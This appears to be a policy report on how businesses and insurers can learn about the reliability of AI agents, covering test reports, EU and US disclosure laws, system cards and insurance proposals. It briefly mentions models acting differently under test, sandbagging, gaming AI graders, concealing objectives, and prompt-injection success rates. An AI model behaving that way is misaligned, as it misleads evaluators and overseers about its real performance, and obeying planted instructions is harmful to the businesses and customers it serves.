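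Some models behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. A customer called "Test User 7" who writes in perfect sentences and has no order history is easy to recognise as a test. The model may then be more careful than it would be with a real customer, or it may do worse than it could. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) among the things that users of GPT-6.2 Astra have to worry about. This is a commentator's judgement rather than a measurement, but it would still be unwise to assume that a model's behaviour in an obvious test is typical.

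The retailer can check for most of these problems by having staff mark a random sample of real conversations in the same way as the test. If they find 15 serious errors in 10,000 real conversations and the test found four, the difference is probably not due to chance. The retailer should then report the higher figure and look for what the test missed. A new release has no real conversations to mark, so its first figures have to come from a test.

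### What a test report should contain

An underwriter can't check for these problems if the retailer supplies only a percentage. The table shows an example of a report that would fill about a page.

| Item | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Version and date | "Vendor A's release 4.2, on version 3 of Developer B's model. Tested 9–13 November." |
| Settings | "Instructions dated 4 November, medium reasoning effort, and the same tools and payment limits as in normal use." |
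| Sample | "10,000 opening messages chosen at random from October's web chats and emails. A second model then played the customer. Each conversation run once." |
| Scoring | "A serious error is a wrong refund or refusal of more than $50. Testers compared the payment record with our returns policy." |
| All runs | "Four serious errors: three wrong refusals and one double payment. A run in October found nine. Vendor A then changed the instructions, and we chose new conversations. There were no other runs." |
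| Testers | "An outside firm that we chose and paid. Vendor A saw the October errors but none of the November conversations beforehand." |
| Access | "Testers could use chat and email and read the agent's instructions. They had no access to Developer B's own test results." |

The settings matter because a model may have several effort levels, and a retailer that tests its agent at one level and runs it at another has tested a different system from the one it uses. A higher level isn't always better. On a benchmark of questions about long professional documents, Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at the level above.

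If the retailer includes a published benchmark score, it should give the benchmark's version and the date. In October, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 62 on Artificial Analysis's index for programming agents. Three weeks later, their published scores were 55 and 58. Both fell by four points, so the likely cause is a change in the index rather than in the models. Developers revise their figures too. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised some of Astra's published results and kept changing others after its launch.

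The description of the sample can be brief. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists each benchmark's number of questions, number of repeats and scoring method in one table. The entry for Omniscience, for example, gives 3,000 questions, which each model answers once. A retailer should also explain how it chose the conversations in its sample, because it wants to estimate its own error rate rather than compare models.

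Scoring is probably the most expensive part. Gallagher Re reported that running Artificial Analysis's whole general index on one model, Claude Opus 4.6, cost just under $5,000. A person who took two minutes to mark each of the retailer's 10,000 conversations would need 333 hours.

The retailer could use another AI model to do the marking, but Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. It is safer to mark what the agent did than what it wrote. EnterpriseOps-Gym, a business benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, grades an agent on the final state of the databases it worked on. For the refund agent, software could compare each payment with the correct amount, and staff could read the cases where the two differ. Staff should also read a sample of the rest, because the software would miss a message that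 promised a refund the agent never paid.

The entry for all runs should include tests that the retailer stopped early or that went badly. In the UK a bad result is likely to be material anyway. A retailer that fears a bad result may prefer not to test at all, but if it does test, the insurer should see both the October and November runs. Together they show that the vendor responded to the errors and that the agent made about twice as many before the vendor responded.

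The strength of a good result as evidence also depends on the access testers had. Trout and colleagues point out that access limits how deep a test can go, and they want insurers to reward applicants who allow more, though they accept that this creates security risks and takes staff time. Access matters most for red teaming. A report of no successful attacks is weak evidence if one tester spent an afternoon typing into the chat window, but much better evidence if four experienced testers spent two weeks on the agent and had read its instructions. A red-team report should therefore give the testers' hours, experience and access, and the most valuable thing they obtained.

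## What a deployer can obtain from the model's developer

The outside firm that tested the refund agent never saw Developer B's own test results. Those results might show how often the model obeys instructions that a fraudster hides in a message, or whether it becomes less reliable in long conversations. The retailer is badly placed to ask for them because its contract is with Vendor A, and only Vendor A has a contract with Developer B. Unless Developer B publishes the results, the retailer needs either a law that entitles it to them or contract terms that require Developer B to share them with Vendor A and Vendor A to share them with the retailer.

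### What the EU makes developers tell vendors

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write two sets of documents. The rule took effect in August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 53*. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the text as of July 2026 and shows no amendments.

One set covers how the developer trained and tested the model, and includes the evaluation results. The developer has to show this set only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and only if they ask. The other set goes to companies that intend to build the model into their own products, as Vendor A did. This second set must give those companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

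The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the vendor's documentation, including the model's intended tasks, release date, size, licence and acceptable use policy, the types of input it takes, and where its training and testing data came from. The list does not include test results, failure rates or past incidents, although a good understanding of a model's limitations ought to include how often it makes mistakes. An underwriter could therefore read all the documentation without learning how often the model makes errors such as inventing a refund rule.

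Neither the retailer nor its insurer has a right to either set. A retailer that built its own agent on the model would probably be in the vendor's position and could ask for the second set. Developers of freely available open-source models do not have to write either set, unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk.

A vendor can get more by asking. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to answer a vendor's further questions, normally within 14 days, if the vendor needs the answer to understand limitations that affect its product. Vendor A could ask whether the model stops following its instructions in long conversations, and after how many messages. That limitation would matter for an agent that argues with customers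 about refunds. Developer B could still withhold trade secrets and confidential business information.

The code comes with a form that shows who receives each item. The AI Office gets the model's size as a figure, while vendors get only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion parameters. Vendors do not receive the descriptions of the training process or of how the developer looked for bias in the training data. The form has no entry for failure rates.

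Under the code, anyone who receives information from the form must keep it confidential. Vendor A may therefore know something important about the model and tell the retailer that it can't share the information. Signatories also keep old versions of the documents for ten years after a model goes on the market. These could help settle a dispute over an old fault, but the retailer has no right to see them either.

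The code may still affect what a British retailer has to do before it buys insurance. The law leaves open whether a reasonable search includes information that a business could get only by pressing its suppliers. If Vendor A can get an answer in two weeks, the retailer will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have obtained the answer, especially if it never asked Vendor A to try.

### What American states make developers publish

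Three American states have passed laws aimed at developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March brought New York's law closer to California's. Illinois will not require developers to have a published safety framework or an outside auditor until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

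The three laws share much of their wording. The Californian version, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires a developer to publish a transparency report with each new model. The report gives the release date, languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, with the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a framework describing how they manage that risk.

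An underwriter can read all of this, but it concerns losses far larger than the retailer's, and a model that did well in these assessments could still apply a returns policy badly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped create a weapon such as a biological one, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. California and Illinois use the same definition. That $1 billion threshold is nearly 5,000 times what the retailer would lose in a weekend of double payments.

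Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two. Every part of the definition involves death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a fault that made thousands of refund agents pay twice would not normally count. Insurers can't obtain the reports through public-records requests, because all three states exempt them (CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) summarises California's exemption). In New York the reports will go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's insurers. The office may share them with other public bodies, but the Act gives insurers no access.

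The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring an annual audit. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can make it read them on site and forbid it to take notes. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the auditor's report. An underwriter could use that copy to judge how well the developer follows its own safety rules, but not how reliable the model is, because the auditor checks only whether the developer has complied with the law.

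| Document | Who receives it | Can the retailer's insurer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: evaluation results | AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| EU: documents for companies building on the model | Vendor | Only if the vendor may pass them on |
| US states: transparency report and safety framework | The public | Yes, apart from redactions |
| US states: incident reports, and assessments of risk from the developer's own use of its models | State officials | No |
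| Illinois: audit report, from 2028 | Developer, which publishes a redacted copy | Redacted copy only |
| New York and Illinois: yearly summary of incidents, from 2028 and 2029 | Governor and legislature | Probably, but the incidents will be anonymous |

Schwarcz and Wolff praised California for choosing mandatory reporting over liability, hoping it would give insurers the data they lack. The laws may provide that data for catastrophes, but they require almost no reporting on the ordinary mistakes a retailer wants to insure against.

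The laws also forbid developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but this ban doesn't cover claims about ordinary performance, such as how well a model handles refunds. State attorneys general enforce the laws, and neither New York's law nor Illinois's gives private companies a right to sue. A retailer that relied on a false transparency report would need another legal basis for its claim.

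### What developers choose to publish

State law allows a developer to include its transparency report in a system card, the developer's own account of a model's tests and safeguards. System cards often cover ordinary failures as well as catastrophic ones, so they are usually the best public source for an underwriter.

A developer's documents can also show that products with different names are the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes the two as configurations of a single model. Fable is available for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. An insurer that counted them as separate models would underestimate its accumulation risk.

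The cards contain some failure rates, but rarely for the task the retailer cares about. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, summarised the card for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. It reports that attackers who tried to plant instructions in the model's coding work succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. This suggests that Fable 5 is harder to trick, but these rates are for coding work, and a refund agent reads customer complaints.

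The risk of fraud also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.41% chance of success, a fraudster who tried 200 times would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. Vendor A could reduce that chance by blocking customers who keep trying, but no system card would show that safeguard.

An underwriter may need to read more than one system card. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports no new worrying signs about the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends) compared with Fable 5. Anthropic had judged Fable 5 to pose very low risk, so a reader has to go back to the Fable 5 card for much of the evidence.

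Like benchmark scores, system cards can change after publication. Two days after Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, it corrected the effort level it had reported for the model's best result on one test and updated its account of some safeguards. The retailer should therefore give its insurer the date of the version it read.

Some developers publish far less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average score was 40, well below the previous year's (Stanford University, *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, 2025). Part of the fall may be due to stricter marking, since the researchers made several indicators harder to meet (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

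The differences between companies matter more to the retailer than the average score. xAI and Midjourney scored only 14, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that they shared nothing about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them. If Vendor A had built its agent on a model from such a company, the retailer would have had no system card worth sending to its insurer. But the scores are a year old, and the models they are based on, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, are older.

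The index scores companies on what they disclose, not on how safe their models are. A developer that published an alarming failure rate would score better than one that published none. An underwriter can use the index to judge how much the retailer could have found out about its model, but should not give a discount for a high score.

### What a contract can add

A contract can give the retailer information that no law entitles it to. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on a state report about AI policy, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that developers, users and the companies between them should have wide freedom to divide liability by contract, and that companies do this more efficiently when fully informed. But the retailer may have to sign the contract before it can see the information it needs to negotiate one.

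The limit on a supplier's liability is usually the first term an insurer should read. Vendor A's limit is $150,000. If a faulty update causes $205,000 of double payments, the retailer or its insurer can recover at most $150,000, even if Vendor A admits fault. Suppose Developer B caused the fault and its contract with Vendor A limits its liability to $20,000. Vendor A then has to pay the other $130,000 itself, so the insurer should also ask whether Vendor A has insurance.

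An indemnity, a promise to pay for another company's losses, covers only the claims it names. An indemnity for copyright claims would not cover claims over wrongly refused refunds. A supplier's warranty is a promise that something is true, for example that Vendor A knows of no unrepaired fault that causes wrong payments. This would help an underwriter because Vendor A would have to check its records before signing. But the underwriter would learn little if Vendor A refused to sign, since a cautious lawyer might refuse any such promise.

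The retailer should also ask for notice of changes. Vendor A could agree to give two weeks' warning, and access to a test copy, before it switches to a new version of the model. For emergency repairs, it could give notice on the same day. It could also agree to report serious faults that other customers find, which Developer B may never hear about. But Vendor A can't warn the retailer of Developer B's changes unless Developer B warns it first.

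A retailer would learn more from a right to audit Developer B, but a single retailer is unlikely to get one. There are so few large developers that even Vendor A may have to accept their standard terms, unless insurers start to demand better ones. The retailer could more realistically ask for copies of any outside audits that Vendor A already has, and for the right to have the agent itself tested.

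The most useful clause may be permission to show confidential information to brokers, insurers and reinsurers that agree to keep it secret. It takes the suppliers little work, because nobody has to write anything new. Without it, a British retailer could learn of a serious fault, promise Vendor A not to reveal it, and still have a duty to give its insurer a fair presentation of the risk. The retailer might meet both obligations by telling the insurer that it holds a confidential report on the model's faults, which could be enough to prompt further questions. But the insurer might then refuse cover until it had seen the report.

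### Which questions remain unanswered

The table shows what the retailer could tell its insurer in a fairly good case, in which Vendor A passes on the EU documents and Developer B publishes a detailed system card.

| Insurer's question | EU documents for vendors | Reports under US state laws | System card | Still unanswered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is it, and what is it meant for? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if the vendor confirms which version it uses |
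| How often does the model invent facts or fall for tricks? | Only if the vendor asks | No | Often, in the developer's own tests | Partly |
| How often does it make mistakes with this retailer's refunds? | No | No | No | Yes, until the retailer tests its agent |
| Which known faults has the developer not repaired? | Only if the vendor asks | Only if they bear on catastrophic risk | Some | Mostly |
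| What has gone wrong for other customers? | No | Only anonymous summaries of the gravest incidents | Rarely | Yes, unless the vendor agrees to report it |
| How good are the developer's safeguards? | No | For catastrophic risks | Partly | Partly |
| When will the model next change? | No | No | No | Yes, unless a contract requires notice |
| Who pays if the model is at fault? | No | No | No | Yes, unless a contract settles it |

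## Whether insurance can make developers disclose more

Developer B could answer several of the questions that the retailer's insurer still has, such as which faults in its model it has not repaired. No law or contract requires it to answer, but it might do so if staying silent cost it money. Economists have a well-known argument that silence usually will be costly. This argument is the main reason to hope that insurance could make developers disclose more, but the AI market only partly meets the conditions it depends on.

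### Why silence can be expensive

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose three developers sell models that suit a business equally well but differ in expected loss per insurance policy: $1,000 for the safest, $3,000 for the middle one and $8,000 for the riskiest. Each developer knows its own figure and can prove it. The insurer doesn't know the figures, so it charges the customers of every developer that doesn't disclose its figure the average. Businesses count the premium as part of a model's cost, so assume that a developer has to cut its price by a dollar for every dollar its customers pay in premium.

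| Who has disclosed | Premium with the safest model | Premium with the middle model | Premium with the riskiest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| The safest developer | $1,000 | $5,500 | $5,500 |
| The safest and middle developers | $1,000 | $3,000 | $8,000 |

The safest developer discloses first, because that saves $3,000 a policy. The insurer then knows that the other two models are riskier, and raises their premium to $5,500. The middle developer can now save $2,500 by disclosing, so it does. Only the riskiest developer still hasn't disclosed, so the insurer can infer its risk. Economists call this process unravelling.

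Disclosure costs money, however. The developer has to run tests, pay someone to confirm the results and accept that competitors may learn from them. Suppose this costs $2,600 a policy. The safest developer still discloses, because it saves $3,000 and comes out $400 ahead. The middle developer would have to spend $2,600 to save $2,500, so it does not disclose. The riskiest developer's customers go on paying $5,500 for an $8,000 risk.

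An insurer could try to prevent this by charging $8,000 for every silent developer's model from the start. The middle developer would then spend $2,600 on disclosure to save $5,000 in premium. But a competing insurer could offer silent developers' customers a premium of $5,500 and break even. The middle developer would prefer that offer, since disclosing costs it $5,600 in all ($3,000 in premium and $2,600 for the disclosure). The insurer charging $8,000 may therefore lose business to its competitor.

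Disclosure costs less per policy when a developer has more insured customers. A set of tests that costs $2.6 million comes to $2,600 a policy for a developer with 1,000 insured customers and $260 for one with 10,000. At $260, the middle developer would disclose too. The largest developers should therefore find disclosure cheapest, unless they fear giving away secrets.

### What the AI market lacks

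The argument fails if developers can't prove what they say, because the riskiest developer could then report $1,000 too. An outside firm can check some claims by testing the model, as Artificial Analysis did when it measured how often models guess, but it can't easily confirm that a developer has no unrepaired faults.

Some claims may become harder to check, even for the developer. In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that its models have become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

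Insurers also have to know that the developer has the facts. Suppose there are six developers, two at each level of risk, and one of each pair has tested its model. The tested developers with the safest and middle models disclose their results. The other four stay silent, three because they never tested and one because it found the worst result. The insurer can't tell which of the four has tested, so it charges their customers the group's average expected loss of $5,000. The developer with the worst result therefore saves its customers $3,000 a policy by staying silent.

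Unravelling also requires insurers to charge more when a developer is silent. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, expects them to, and compares the extra charge to a tax on opacity. Cyber insurance gives some reason to doubt this, since outside security scores had no meaningful effect on premiums. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that cyber cover is profitable anyway, because insurers can predict their total losses from crude measures such as a customer's size and industry. Trout, who works for AIUC, finds this encouraging, since even a crude premium rises as a company does more with AI. But it is discouraging for disclosure, because an insurer that makes money without knowing which model is safer has little reason to pay to find out.

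Finally, a developer loses nothing by withholding information unless its customers buy insurance and care about the premium. Many businesses rely on silent cover, and an insurer that never asks which model a business uses can't vary the price by model. Even a perfectly accurate price might not matter much. In the example, the gap between the safest and riskiest models is $7,000 a policy, and the retailer could easily spend more than that moving its refund agent to another model and retesting it.

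### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Lawmakers could require developers to disclose every test result they have, instead of relying on market pressure. But the insurance economists Neil Doherty and Paul Thistle showed in 1996 that such a rule can backfire, because people who must tell their insurer what they know may avoid learning about their own risks.

In the example with six developers, testing looks attractive to one that has not tested its model and thinks all three levels of risk are equally likely, provided it may hide a bad result. Its customers will pay $1,000 or $3,000 after a good result and $5,000, the price for silent developers, after a bad one. That averages $3,000, compared with $5,000 if it doesn't test.

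Now suppose developers must disclose any test results they have. A developer that discloses nothing must then be untested, so the insurer charges its customers $4,000. If a developer does test, its customers will pay $1,000, $3,000 or $8,000, which also averages $4,000. The developer would pay for the test and risk the $8,000 premium with no expected saving.

Genetic testing raises the same problem. People may refuse a test that could lead to earlier treatment if they would have to report the result to a life insurer. A 2008 US law stops health insurers from using genetic results to set premiums, but it does not cover life insurance. Critics of such bans argue that they lead to adverse selection, because people who learn they are at high risk will buy more cover at the average price.

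Developers have better reasons to test than the example suggests. A person can't do much about an inherited gene, but a developer can use a bad result to improve its model, and businesses won't buy a model that nobody has tested. Developers are probably most tempted not to test for faults that are expensive to repair and that customers seldom notice. For example, few customers choose a model by how well it follows instructions late in a long customer-service conversation.

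An insurer can remove this temptation by naming the tests it requires and refusing cover without them, but that works only for faults the insurer has thought of. The law could instead extend the duty of disclosure to what a developer ought to know. The UK's duty of fair presentation partly does this by requiring a reasonable search, but the search covers only available information, which probably excludes the results of tests nobody has run. A broader duty would have to cover what a competent developer would have tested for, and courts would struggle to apply it while developers disagree about which tests a competent one runs.

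### Demands that reach developers through their customers

The retailer's insurer can't question Developer B directly, but it can refuse to insure the retailer until it gets an answer. The retailer would then press Vendor A, which would press Developer B. A large developer can ignore one retailer, but it would find it harder to ignore a question that every insurer asks, especially if vendors were losing sales over it.

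Vendors may be best placed to get developers to disclose more. Trout explains that large businesses often hesitate to buy from young AI companies, so these companies use insurance and safety certificates to reassure buyers. If Vendor A can't get a certificate without Developer B's test results, Vendor A has much more at stake than any single retailer does.

Insurers have influenced manufacturers this way before. Weil recounts how fire insurers backed a laboratory for testing electrical equipment in 1894, because they paid when faulty wiring burned a building down. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories. Manufacturers pay for its tests, and its mark now appears on billions of products. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on several measures, including how well they avoid hitting pedestrians.

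Neither example depended on manufacturers disclosing information. A laboratory can burn a cable or crash a car without seeing the maker's files. AI insurers could likewise pool their money and test the main models as ordinary users do. They would learn how often each model invents facts, but not what has gone wrong for other customers or when the developer plans to change the model.

Cyber insurers have also partnered with cloud providers, which already hold much of the information insurers want about their policyholders. A developer could offer something similar by reporting, with the retailer's permission, how many requests the refund agent makes and how many fail. The insurer would learn more about the retailer but almost nothing about the developer's model.

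Competition weakens all of these demands, because a business can go to an insurer that asks for less. Insurers could agree to refuse customers of developers that don't disclose enough, but in the United States that might be illegal. Trout notes that the McCarran-Ferguson Act protects insurers from much of federal antitrust law, but not if they organise a boycott. A shared list of questions that each insurer could use or ignore would be legally safer.

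### Policies that exclude the model's failures

An insurer that can't learn enough about a model can refuse to pay for its failures, as Trout and colleagues suggest insurers do for now. The retailer would then carry a risk it understands even less than the insurer does. It would want Vendor A or Developer B to promise to pay for such losses, and a developer that makes many such promises has good reason to improve its model.

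Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it has given some customers indemnities with no upper limit, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Smaller customers may get less generous terms. In the earlier illustration, Developer B owed Vendor A at most $20,000.

An exclusion also removes the insurer's main reason to ask about the model. An insurer that won't pay when the model fails can set the premium without knowing how often it fails, so it needs information about the model only after a loss. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses customers for a month. The insurer, which normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, blames the model, while the retailer blames Vendor A's instructions. Developer B may be the only company that knows whether the model changed that month, and by then it has a strong reason not to say,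 because the answer could make it liable.

Insurers could get developers to disclose more by offering to remove an exclusion in return. A policy might cover failures of any model whose developer, for example, discloses the date of each version, failure rates in agreed tests and known faults, and gives two weeks' notice of changes. The developer could then advertise that businesses can fully insure their use of its model. Because a few developers supply most of the market, if one accepted, the others would be under great pressure to follow. If they all refused, though, the exclusion would apply to most companies that use AI, and insurers would find the policy hard to sell.

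### The insurance that developers buy for themselves

A developer that applies for its own liability insurance has to answer its insurer's questions. In the UK it would itself owe the duty of fair presentation, and the insurer could avoid the policy if the developer left out a serious test result. But the developer gives its answers in confidence. They would help the retailer's insurer only if somebody published them or the same company insured both businesses, and a shared insurer might have promised not to use them elsewhere.

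The largest developers haven't been able to buy much cover. *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (Dey, October 2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. One source told the newspaper that the real figure was much lower, but all the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might lose in the lawsuits against it. Aon's head of cyber risk said that insurers in general lacked "enough capacity" for model providers.

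Anthropic agreed to pay a group of authors $1.5 billion in a copyright settlement, five times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's insurance cover. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic was using some of its own money for settlements, and Sellers confirms from the prospectus that insurance did not pay the whole sum.

Nolan reports that the prospectus warned of far larger losses from a catastrophic incident, which "no single insurer", and perhaps not even the whole industry, might have enough capacity to pay. Anthropic's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). The filing also questions whether insurers have the expertise, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). Companies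 word such warnings broadly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence about how much cover Anthropic could buy.

An insurer has influence over a developer only if losing the cover would matter to the developer. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes, so it takes in $300 million in a little over three days. A company with that much revenue could do without a $300 million policy if the insurer's questions became too intrusive.

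A developer could set up a captive, an insurance company that it owns. Dey reports that OpenAI had discussed one by October 2025, and Trout notes that Google and Microsoft already have them. A captive does nothing for disclosure, because it belongs to the company whose risks it is meant to judge. If the captive buys reinsurance, an outside underwriter will ask questions, but the developer can decide how much reinsurance to buy. Smaller developers that can't afford a captive would have to accept whatever outside insurers demand, so insurance could make them disclose more without changing what the companies with the most widely used models disclose.

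Liability insurance may even make a developer more secretive, because its insurer gains if evidence of fault stays hidden, as in cyber insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout's longer paper, acknowledges examples of insurers encouraging customers to hide information. Trout proposes that the law require more transparency and make developers liable for certain catastrophes whether or not they were negligent. Hiding evidence of fault would then save the insurer less, because the developer would be liable anyway. In the 1910s, American states similarly made employers liable for workplace injuries regardless of fault, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Insurers' safety inspectors contributed to that decline, though factories were also changing for other reasons.

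### Compulsory insurance

Developers could not avoid an insurer's questions so easily if the law required them to have insurance, as Weil, a law professor, thinks it should. A company that couldn't pay the damages it might owe, which lawyers call judgment-proof, has little reason to insure against them because it can't lose more than it owns.

Under Weil's proposal, the government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay it. Insurers would judge how safe each developer was from the computing power behind its models, the results of its evaluations and the ways customers use the models. They could hire outside testers and write safety rules into the policy. Each policy would last a year and cover the developer's whole business. Some changes, such as training a more powerful model or releasing a model for anyone to download, would require a new assessment. A developer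 that refused to answer insurers' questions would pay more, or would find no insurer and be unable to operate legally.

Insurers can be judgment-proof too, so Weil also wants the law to make them disclose their risk assessments and to hold them liable for false ones. Suppose an insurer has $2 billion in capital, and its customer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. The insurer can lose only its $2 billion, so its expected loss is $2 million a year, and the premium will reflect only 0.2% of the expected harm. Others would have to read the insurer's risk assessment to learn about the rest.

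Published assessments would help the retailer's insurer more than any of the other proposals. Weil argues that there is precedent for them, since American insurers already file their prices and policy forms with state regulators. But the cyber filings mostly contained simple formulas and little information about any particular customer. An assessment of Developer B would have to be much more detailed to be useful.

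Publishing the assessments could also make them worse. A developer may tell its insurer less if competitors will read the result. If an insurer spends heavily on investigating a developer, other insurers could use its findings to offer a lower price without doing the work. An insurer that is liable for false statements might write only vague ones. Regulators could reduce these problems by publishing each assessment after a delay, or by letting only insurers read it and making them share the cost.

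Trout would rather begin with a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. The main developers would insure one another against catastrophes. Each would pay according to its risk, and none would control the board. Because members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, they have a strong reason to demand test results from one another. They are also competitors, so the mutual's staff would have to keep each member's secrets from the rest.

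If the developers would not form a mutual, Trout would have the government require them to carry catastrophe insurance and push insurers to provide it through a joint company. In the longer paper, Trout specifies that the requirement should cover catastrophes but not routine losses, and that developers should not be able to meet it with captives they own outright.

Trout's best evidence comes from nuclear power. American reactor owners buy some of their cover from a mutual and some from a joint company, and both inspect plants. By the 1970s, despite having very little data, insurers had estimated the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor runs. That proved roughly right, while a government report of the time estimated one in 20,000. AI developers may be harder to inspect, because a reactor's design changes slowly and a government regulator already watches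 every plant. The regulator's presence also makes it hard to tell how much of the industry's later improvement was due to insurers.

Weil and Trout seem to disagree about catastrophes. Weil expects the most extreme ones to have little effect on premiums, while Trout thinks insurers price such risks well if they know they are covering them. Both could be right, because the insurer in the illustration loses the same $2 billion whether the catastrophe costs $10 billion or $1 trillion. It will therefore investigate how likely a catastrophe is but has no financial reason to investigate how severe one could be.

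The obvious objection to compulsory insurance is that no one sells enough of it. A large developer would hardly notice a required minimum of $300 million, but if the minimum were $100 billion, insurers may refuse to sell and the law would amount to a ban. Weil accepts that private insurers can't cover the worst cases, and notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Weil suggests making every leading developer pay part of the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American law does with reactor owners. That would give developers a reason to examine each other's safeguards even without an insurer. Weil also suggests that the government pay for losses above a certain limit, as it does for terrorism.

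Weil is less sympathetic to the complaint that premiums might slow developers down, arguing that a developer that can't afford to insure what it does should do something else. This is persuasive if the premium roughly matches the risk. An insurer that knows little about a safe model may charge too much to cover it, although the developer could then lower the premium by disclosing more.

### Licensed verifiers

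The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would rely on licensed inspectors rather than insurers. Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. OpenAI endorsed it in September (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026).

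The bill would make the largest developers hire an independent verification organisation, a private body with a government licence. The requirement would apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion that spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It would have 72 hours to alert the government if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million a day for each violation.

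| | Weil's compulsory insurance | Trout's mutual | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Those that insurers can price and pay for | Catastrophes | Catastrophes |
| Who checks the developer | Its insurer, or testers the insurer hires | An insurer that the developers own together | A licensed verifier that the developer hires |
| What the checker can lose by being wrong | Its capital | Its members' money | Its licence |
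| What outsiders can read | The insurer's risk assessment | Whatever other laws require | The developer's safety framework and transparency reports, and a redacted audit of its compliance |

Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the financial crisis of 2008, companies that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the agencies competed by being lenient. Verifiers could do the same. Governments could withdraw the licences of lenient verifiers, but Weil doubts that governments have the expertise to recognise them. Governments with that expertise would have less need for private verifiers.

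The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) tries to prevent this. A verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and report where its money comes from. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophes, unless it had already identified the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. That exception gives verifiers a good reason to write down what they find, but it may also lead them to list every conceivable weakness, which would make their reports less useful.

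Some in the industry object to the inspections themselves. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a critic of an earlier draft who called its auditing regime "aggressive" and complained about how much data developers would have to share.

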